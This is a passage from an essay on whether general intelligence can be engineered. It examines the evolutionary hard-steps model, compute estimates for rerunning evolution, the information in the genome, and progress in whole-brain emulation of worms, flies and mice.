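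Convergent evolution also does not extend to human-level intelligence, which evolved only once as far as we know. That could mean the last stretch was very hard to evolve. But the first species to reach that level may prevent a second from doing so, since people now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have driven many other species to extinction.

### What the timing shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our late arrival is evidence that intelligent life is rare. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to match. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to do so near the end of the time available.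 Carter thought the second possibility better explained our late arrival.

He proposed that evolution had to complete a small number of *hard steps*, each with an expected wait longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take, on average, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about people who open all five within the hour, and in one such run the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took less time than the others, but the three hard ones took about as long as each other. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical successful run, because nobody who spent much longer on it could have finished within the hour.

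Some simple mathematics shows how many hard steps there could have been. The chance of completing one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance of completing n of them in order is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that finish before their habitable time T runs out,

P(finished by t) = (t/T)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is n/(n + 1) of T, a result that appears in Carter (2007), *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*. Earth has used about 4.4 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80 per cent, which is the average for four hard steps. With seven, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight.

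Hard steps also tend to spread out over the whole period. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The model therefore counts against the idea that human brains needed a long run of lucky accidents, but it allows for a single accident, however improbable.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how unlikely the steps were, considering up to four: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells (those with a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They began with almost no opinion about how long each step should take, allowing expected waits from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, then revised their beliefs using dates from fossils and genetics. The table shows how strongly they believed that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence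 in time.

| Steps counted | Belief before using the dates | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years over most of these steps, so very short waits are unlikely. But the dates can't be used to distinguish a long wait from an absurdly long one, because a planet where intelligence evolved would have much the same history in either case. The probability that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give to absurdly long waits therefore depends on the range they allowed at the start. They think much narrower limits would be unreasonable, and acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse their result.

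### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter assumed that only chance held evolution back. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Nothing like us could have survived during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. On this view, we arrived late because the conditions we need appeared late, regardless of how easily intelligence evolves under those conditions.

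They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once really did. The ancestors of plants and algae gained photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by taking in bacteria that could already do it. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing with different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case. In other cases, the first organism to make a breakthrough may have used up the opportunity and kept rivals from repeating it.

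Mills and colleagues claim to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. They also accept that the rise in oxygen may itself have been luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their calculation in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. Shorter waits became more plausible, but they still assigned a probability of more than 60 per cent to waits so long that a planet would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligence. Neither side can settle the question from Earth's history alone, so Mills and colleagues suggest looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If oxygen-rich air is common on older Earth-like planets, most of the early steps cannot have been very hard.

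There is some evidence about the first step, the origin of life. Biologists recently dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, soon after Earth had oceans. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses this date to calculate odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, even allowing for the selection effect. The date may be wrong, and such planets may be rare. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, reaches odds of more than 10 to 1 using a more disputed argument that treats our existence as evidence that life starts easily. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be rare despite its early start on Earth.

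The origin of life is the least important step for engineers, because they already have computers and don't have to invent cells. If all the steps that took luck came before the first nervous systems, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe and intelligence could still be fairly easy to build.

The later step that would matter most is language. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution faced two exceptionally hard problems, the genetic code and symbolic language, and that both were hard for the same reason. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. For example, a cell's DNA encodes the molecules that the cell uses to read DNA. Similarly, a new word is useless to a speaker if nobody else understands it. Prokopenko and colleagues call their account a conjecture, but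 if it is right, people can give a machine the hardest part of human intelligence ready-made.

### The cost of running evolution again

Engineers could in principle build intelligence without understanding it, by simulating evolution on computers until intelligence appeared. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so they imagined simulating a billion years of activity in all those neurons within one year, which means the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life.

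The cost then depends on how much detail each neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of a neuron's life. Models that treat groups of neurons together could be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, which brings the cost down to as little as one operation. The most detailed models need about 10¹⁰. The required speed is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ operations a second

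at the low end, and 10⁴⁴ at the high end. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their upper figure follows from their inputs, but their lower figure is 1,000 times too small. To reach it, each neuron would have to need only one operation every 17 minutes or so.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that a straightforward rerun of evolution is out of reach. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer they knew of performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ would take about a century and reaching 10³⁴ about 120 years.

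These figures are speeds, whereas estimates for AI training usually give the total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected low end comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in total. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation as one of several reference points for forecasting advanced AI. Her "evolution anchor" was about 10⁴¹ operations, within a factor of about three of the corrected total and hundreds of times the total implied by the published low end.

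| | Speed needed to finish in a year (operations a second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, from their inputs | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 3 × 10³³ | 10⁴¹ |
| Largest AI training runs of 2026 (rough extrapolation) | 10²⁰ | a few times 10²⁷ |

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest in 2026 would take a few times 10²⁷. Even if the true figure is 10²⁸, Cotra's anchor is ten trillion times larger.

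All the estimates for evolution could be far too high or too low. They may be too high because much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that a better-directed search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 factors of ten. The estimates may be too low because they cover only the animals' brains. A simulation would also need bodies and a world, and copying the real world molecule by molecule would take far too much computation. And if intelligence arose here by luck, say on only one living planet in a million, engineers might have to simulate a million planets to be reasonably sure of getting it.

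Forecasters still rely on estimates of computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions much more rigorously. A thousandfold error in a widely discussed range is a good reason to do so.

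### Learning from minds that already exist

AI systems can now write software and prove difficult theorems after training that used perhaps a ten-trillionth of the computing in Cotra's anchor. Developing such abilities therefore doesn't require as much computing as repeating evolution would. This doesn't show that the rest of evolution's computation was wasted, because the training totals leave out what it took to produce the brains, languages and mathematics behind the text that the models learned from. Similarly, the year a student takes to learn calculus doesn't include the time people took to invent it.

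But even if evolution needed a one in a trillion accident to produce language, people can train a machine on what they have written without another such accident. Doubts about evolution's luck therefore weaken the case for machine intelligence less than they did in 2012, when it was less clear that a program could learn so much from text. The results of training are also easier to interpret than the history of life, because we would be here to see them whether or not the training worked.

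Text helps less with abilities that people cannot easily put into words, such as handling objects and learning skills through long practice. Evolution's record is still a useful guide to these abilities, and it is fairly encouraging. Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn from experience throughout their lives, though their brains have evolved separately for a very long time. If continual learning required extraordinary luck, that luck probably came very early, in nerve cells themselves or in the first simple networks they formed.

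## How much of human intelligence DNA specifies

Evolution may have needed luck to produce a way of building minds, but each child inherits the result, mainly through DNA. Biologists have now sequenced the whole human genome. If DNA holds a recipe for intelligence that human designers lack, that recipe can be no longer than the genome.

### Less than a gigabyte

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the matched chemical units that form the rungs of DNA's ladder. Each position has four possibilities, so recording it takes two binary digits, or bits:

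3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

*Lost in translation*, a neuroscience paper, compares the amount of information in the human genome to what an old compact disc holds. Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how much information it would take to list the brain's wiring. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ as the target of a connection takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

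10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

A small animal's genome is large enough to specify all the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which needs 302² = 91,204 bits. Its genome of about 100 million base pairs could store that table about 2,000 times.

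The length of a genome is a poor measure of how much useful information it contains. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person. About 45 per cent of the human genome is transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves elsewhere in the genome. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), well over 90 per cent of these have no function. So the part that matters for building a person is probably much smaller than the full 0.78 gigabytes.

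### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls this mismatch between genome and brain the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome has no room for a list of connections, so it has to contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire any number of neurons into a grid, and the grid would be the same every time. *Lost in translation* therefore goes too far in concluding from the mismatch alone that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ from person to person.

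Rules of this kind can produce elaborate behaviour without any learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the same kind of burrow as its biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because an animal that can feed itself at birth usually outcompetes one that needs a month to learn how.

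Learning is useful when the surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the trees are. Inheritance and learning often work together. Rats have neurons that become active in particular places and so form a map. These neurons start working the first time a pup explores outside the nest, and the map's contents depend on where the pup goes.

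Zador concludes that training a neural network combines the roles of evolution and learning, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning". He wants engineers to build more structure into networks. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* describes a small success by a student in Zador's laboratory, who gave a simulated worm part of the wiring of *C. elegans*, about two dozen neurons. The worm learned to swim much faster than without that wiring.

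### Squeezing a network through a smaller one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far they could compress a neural network's connections without losing its skill. They used two networks. The large one, which corresponds to the brain, performs a task. The small one, which corresponds to the genome, receives the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The experiment went as follows:

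1. Give the large network random connections and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the strengths of those connections.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the ones that the small network generates.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

Finally, the researchers measured how well the large network did with only the generated connections, which corresponds to an animal's ability at birth. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks in the table.

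| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

In a video game called BeamRider, the large network still played almost as well as a trained one after compression of about 3,500 times.

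The compressed networks began with higher scores but did not learn any faster. The one for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random network. But when Shuvaev and colleagues used the one for photographs as the starting point for learning to read house numbers, it did as well as a full copy of the trained network, although it transferred 92 times fewer parameters.

Compression also discouraged networks from learning odd ways of moving that scored well. Ordinary networks controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back. With a network compressed about fivefold, the cheetah ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed network adapted much sooner, because the ordinary one first had to unlearn its odd movements.

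A compression factor of a few thousand is far below 600,000, but the factor can rise as networks grow, since 10 binary digits are enough to label 1,000 neurons and 37 are enough for 100 billion. A bigger difference from biology is that the experimenters copied what the large network had learned back into the small one. Animals cannot write what they learn into their DNA, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biologically unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that some skills have short descriptions, but much weaker evidence about how hard those descriptions are to find by mutation and selection.

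### Too simple to design

The blogger Malmesbury argued in 2025 that organisms are too simple for people to design, although people usually attribute the difficulty to their complexity.

The argument depends on a limit to how much information natural selection can maintain. Each child has about 70 new mutations. In the simplest model, if U of them are harmful, the population's average reproductive success settles at e^(−U) of what it would be without harmful mutations. If every letter of the genome mattered and all 70 were harmful, this fraction would be about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and a couple would need about 5 × 10³⁰ children to replace themselves. With one harmful mutation per child, they would need five or six. The model is crude, because real individuals only have to do better than their rivals, but it explains why most of the genome must be able to change without doing much harm.

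Chance also limits how much DNA can specify. In a population of N, selection can hardly act on a mutation that changes an individual's expected number of offspring by less than about 1/(2N), so the mutation spreads or disappears mostly by chance, a process called *genetic drift*. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that the common ancestors of people and chimpanzees had an effective population of about 198,000, which puts the threshold at roughly one part in 400,000. Changing one of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections would normally have a far smaller effect. So even if the genome had room for a list of these connections, selection could not keep the list accurate.

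Evolution is therefore under pressure to find designs that need few instructions. Engineers prefer to give each part one job and keep the parts from interfering with one another, because otherwise they can't understand what they have built. Designs of this kind need more parts, and so a longer description.

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that swims towards oxygen, has a genome of about 4.2 million base pairs, or one megabyte. The bacterium is only a few thousandths of a millimetre long, so the oxygen level is almost the same at both ends, and a sensor at each end, which an engineer might give a swimming robot, would detect little difference. The bacterium swims roughly straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the oxygen level has been rising, it waits longer before it tumbles. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds when heading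 towards oxygen and 1 second when heading away. One run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds.

In still water, the bacteria gather near the surface, where the oxygen is. Because they are slightly denser than water, the crowded layer sinks in plumes that carry oxygen down to the cells below. No gene specifies these plumes, and a designer who simulated one bacterium in motionless water would never see them. This suggests that some designs can be found only by trying things in the real world.

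The evolved radio is another example of such a design. But it limits what the argument can prove, because engineers set up the trial. Physicists have also worked out how the plumes form, so people may still be able to understand and copy a design that nobody would have thought of. Malmesbury's point is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write out a mind from first principles, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will train one.

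### What reads the genome

A description is short or long only in relation to whatever reads it. The word "Hamlet" is enough for someone who has the play on a shelf. Mathematicians express this by comparing the shortest programs that produce the same result x on two machines, A and B:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of those programs, and c is the length of a program that makes A imitate B. For the genome, B is a fertilised egg in a womb. If A is a computer, the imitating program has to simulate the egg and its chemistry, so a programmer would need more than the genome's 0.78 gigabytes to grow a person on a computer.

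How much the egg adds is unclear. It contains proteins and chemical marks on the DNA that the embryo needs. *The Genomic Code*, by the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney, points out that the parents' own genomes directed how these were made, so they are not a wholly separate source of information. Physics contributes more. A protein folds because of forces between its atoms, which the genome does not have to encode.

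Mitchell and Cheney argue that the genome is best understood as a compact *generative model*. They compare it to the middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that can compress pictures of horses into a small set of numbers and then use a decoder to expand those numbers into new pictures of horses. Evolution similarly compresses information into the genome, and the developing embryo expands it. Few genes correspond to a single feature of the body, much as no single number in the middle layer represents a leg. Unlike the autoencoder, the embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently.

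In *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (Quanta Magazine, June 2026), Philip Ball rejects the comparison with human technology. People have about 20,000 genes but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. Some enhancers are millions of letters away from the genes they affect, and a protein motor has to pull the DNA into a loop to bring the two together. The same regulatory protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. Ball concludes that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, and doubts that AI models could predict what a genome will do from its sequence alone.

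The two accounts agree more than this suggests. Both reject the idea that the genome is a blueprint, and both hold that what a gene does depends on its surroundings. But Mitchell and Cheney expect that the process can be captured in mathematics, and Ball doubts it. Ball's evidence persuasively shows that it will be hard to extract a recipe for intelligence by reading DNA. It does not show that the genome is unlike an algorithm, since many programs also behave differently depending on their inputs.

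The other reply to the arithmetic is that experience shapes much of an adult brain's wiring. The same baby could learn Finnish or Yoruba, so the genome cannot contain either language. Many different wirings must also work about equally well, because even genetically identical animals in nearly identical surroundings develop differently. The genome therefore has to produce only one of a vast number of brains that can learn, so the 460 terabytes is a poor measure of how much a designer would have to specify.

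### The difference from a chimpanzee

Deutsch's guess that AI lacks only one idea assumes that human DNA differs little from chimpanzee DNA, and that a small difference in DNA means a small difference in ideas.

Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* explains that the usual figure for the similarity between human and chimpanzee genomes, 98.8 per cent, covers only the stretches that line up. The remaining 1.2 per cent is about 37 million letters. Yoo and colleagues sequenced six ape species almost completely and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species. Live Science puts the difference between humans and chimpanzees at about 15 per cent on this kind of direct comparison.

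That number exaggerates the difference that matters. Measured the same way, two chimpanzees can differ by up to 9 per cent. Much of the mismatch is repetitive DNA, where a single event can add or remove a long block. The Panda's Thumb argues that each gap should therefore count as one difference, whatever its length. Yoo and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to repetitive regions being hard to align.

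The first assumption therefore still holds. According to the US genome institute NHGRI, the typical human protein has acquired just one unique change since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, and people differ from chimpanzees about 60 times less than from mice. Biologists disagree about which changes matter most. Many have focused on the DNA that regulates genes. Evan Eichler, who worked on the ape genomes, says in *what ape genomes are teaching us* that new genes and large rearrangements may have played a much bigger role than scientists thought. Several genes that only people have, including SRGAP2C and NOTCH2NL, appear to have influenced the evolution of the frontal cortex.

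The second assumption is much weaker. Correcting one character can make a million-line program work, but nobody could write the program just by knowing that character. A common reply to Deutsch is that the step from chimpanzee to human may well be small, but engineers would first have to know how to build a chimpanzee. Similarly, Zador thought in 2019 that human intelligence might be "only a small step away" once machines matched a mouse, but that they were nowhere near doing so.

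AI has not developed in that order. Machines now prove difficult theorems, but robots are still far less skilled with their hands than chimpanzees. Engineers evidently did not have to match chimpanzees before building machines that can do things chimpanzees cannot, which weakens the reply. It also weakens Deutsch's inference, because evolution's last step is a poor guide to what engineers still need if they are not following evolution's route.

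A small genetic change could also have had a large effect outside the genome. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology between modern people and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference", and puts symbolic language first among its causes. Once people could tell one another what they had learned, knowledge could build up over generations without further changes in DNA. In that case, much of the difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee comes from recorded knowledge, which comparing genomes will not reveal.

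### Short recipes that are hard to find

The size of the genome counts against one possible barrier to building general intelligence, that a mind needs more instructions than people could write. Turing guessed that a program that could play the imitation game would need a billion binary digits, about a sixth of what the genome can hold. The genome's size also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers need a model of the finished brain, since an embryo grows a brain without one.

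A short recipe can still be extremely hard to find. The number of possible genomes as long as ours has almost two billion digits, and knowing the length of the right one does not help anyone find it among them. The genome's size therefore does not settle whether people only lack the right methods or face a practical barrier, in which no search they could carry out would find an equally good recipe for machines.

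Engineers have already found some short recipes. A program that defines and trains a small language model takes a few hundred lines of code, plus standard software. With more computing power and data, much the same recipe can produce a network with 70 billion internal numbers, which at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes. Like the genome, the code specifies almost nothing about any particular connection and relies on the world outside it for the rest. The genome's recipe is better in at least one respect, because it produces a learner that needs far less text. Nobody yet knows how much of the genome's 0.78 gigabytes is responsible for that.

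## Whether a brain can be copied in software

Engineers might not need a recipe like the genome's if they could copy the adult brain it produces. *Whole-brain emulation* is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers relied more on this route than on evolution. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. A working copy of a human brain would prove that a computer can have general intelligence, even if nobody ever learned to design a mind.

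*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match what the brain does, whereas an emulation has to do it through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up.

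### From tissue to program

The work has four steps:

1. Record as many neurons as possible in the living animal, and switch some of them on and off to see how the others respond.
2. Preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and synapse (a junction where one neuron signals to another). The result is a wiring map, or *connectome*.
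3. Write a program with the same wiring, and use the recordings to set how its neurons and synapses behave.
4. Compare the program with the animal, especially in situations that nobody used to set it up.

The wiring map cannot replace the recordings because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The table, based mainly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far researchers have got.

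| Animal | Neurons | Share of wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% | About 1 million |
| Person | 86 billion | 0.00007% | About 100 |

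### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, after 15 years of work. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Forty years later, nobody has a program that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet follow a chemical trail or learn.

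Missing measurements explain much of this. Researchers have electrical recordings from only a few types of worm neuron, so modellers have to guess many of their models' settings or borrow them from other species. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can act between cells not connected by a synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation includes them. White's map combined parts of several worms, even though up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

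Recent recordings have begun to fill the gaps. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes other than those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside synapses. The same year, another group recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms, but each recording lasted only 16 minutes and sampled the neurons less than twice a second.

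BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, used data of this kind to simulate 136 neurons in a virtual body that zigzags towards food. Its makers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings for only five cells, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled the worm's. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted activity about 14 seconds ahead. Their error fell steadily with more data, and if that trend continued, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The current limit looks like a gap in methods, though closing it would take a lot of laboratory work.

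The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an almost complete version of it into a program. They gave all 127,400 neurons the same simple rule:

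dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, which raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per excitatory synapse or lowers it by the same amount per inhibitory synapse. This change fades within a few milliseconds. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

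Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275. They took the others from earlier work, as well as predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. When they activated the program's sugar-tasting neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, also became active. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

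Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The program instead predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found 91 per cent of them correct. That figure overstates how well the program predicts, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a type of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and usually it doesn't. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent on those. A fairer measure is that 10 of the 11 types predicted to produce the movement did so, compared with 14 of all 106. On the other 58 predictions, the program was right 84 per cent of the time.

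The program made wrong predictions about some neurons that work by inhibiting others, because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed on a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the program leaves out. Both failures have ordinary explanations that researchers can test by adding spontaneous activity and neuropeptides to the program.

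### A fly with a body

In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team, which included Shiu, connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. The team chose by hand how those neurons would affect the body. The virtual fly barely uses its vision, and it can't learn.

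Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, who had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the simulated body could already walk and groom, so the brain model only selected which behaviour to run. A script with three rules, one each for dust, sugar and everything else, would have produced much the same video.

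An experiment published in August showed how misleading such a video can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Lifelike behaviour therefore does not show that anyone has copied a brain, because a trained part of the system may be producing that behaviour.

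Researchers can now rely less on such trained parts. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that turns commands into movements. Hobbyists soon posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most of the simulations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

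### The mouse

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses detected by software. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they have both wiring and activity from one animal. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

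Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from the same part of the brain. The data covered 900 minutes of activity from 67,000 neurons, along with the mice's eye and body movements. The network learned a common core from eight mice, and for a new mouse the researchers had to retrain only the parts that handle input and output. It then predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos. Its internal connections came from training rather than from the mouse's wiring, so it is a simulation in the sense used by Zanichelli and colleagues. Its success shows that much of these neurons' activity is predictable, which counts against the idea that brains are too complex to model usefully.

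Recording a whole mouse brain in this way may never be possible, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then use that to infer what nobody can record in larger animals.

### The price of a human copy

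Computing power is not the main obstacle. A Japanese group has simulated 68 billion neurons, about as many as in a human cerebellum, although the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Its connections came from statistical averages, so it wasn't a copy of anyone's cerebellum.

Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, or roughly $100 billion for a human brain. This projection is optimistic because human neurons are harder to trace than those of small animals. In the largest human sample so far, about a cubic millimetre, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the tracing of each neuron. At that pace the whole brain would take about 150 million person-years,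 so software would have to make nearly all the corrections. The projected cost also excludes finding out how the cells behave.

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, brains with fewer than a million neurons could be faithfully copied within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away". Advances in AI could considerably shorten the time needed to trace neurons, but would help less with measurements that need living tissue.

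### What a failed copy would show

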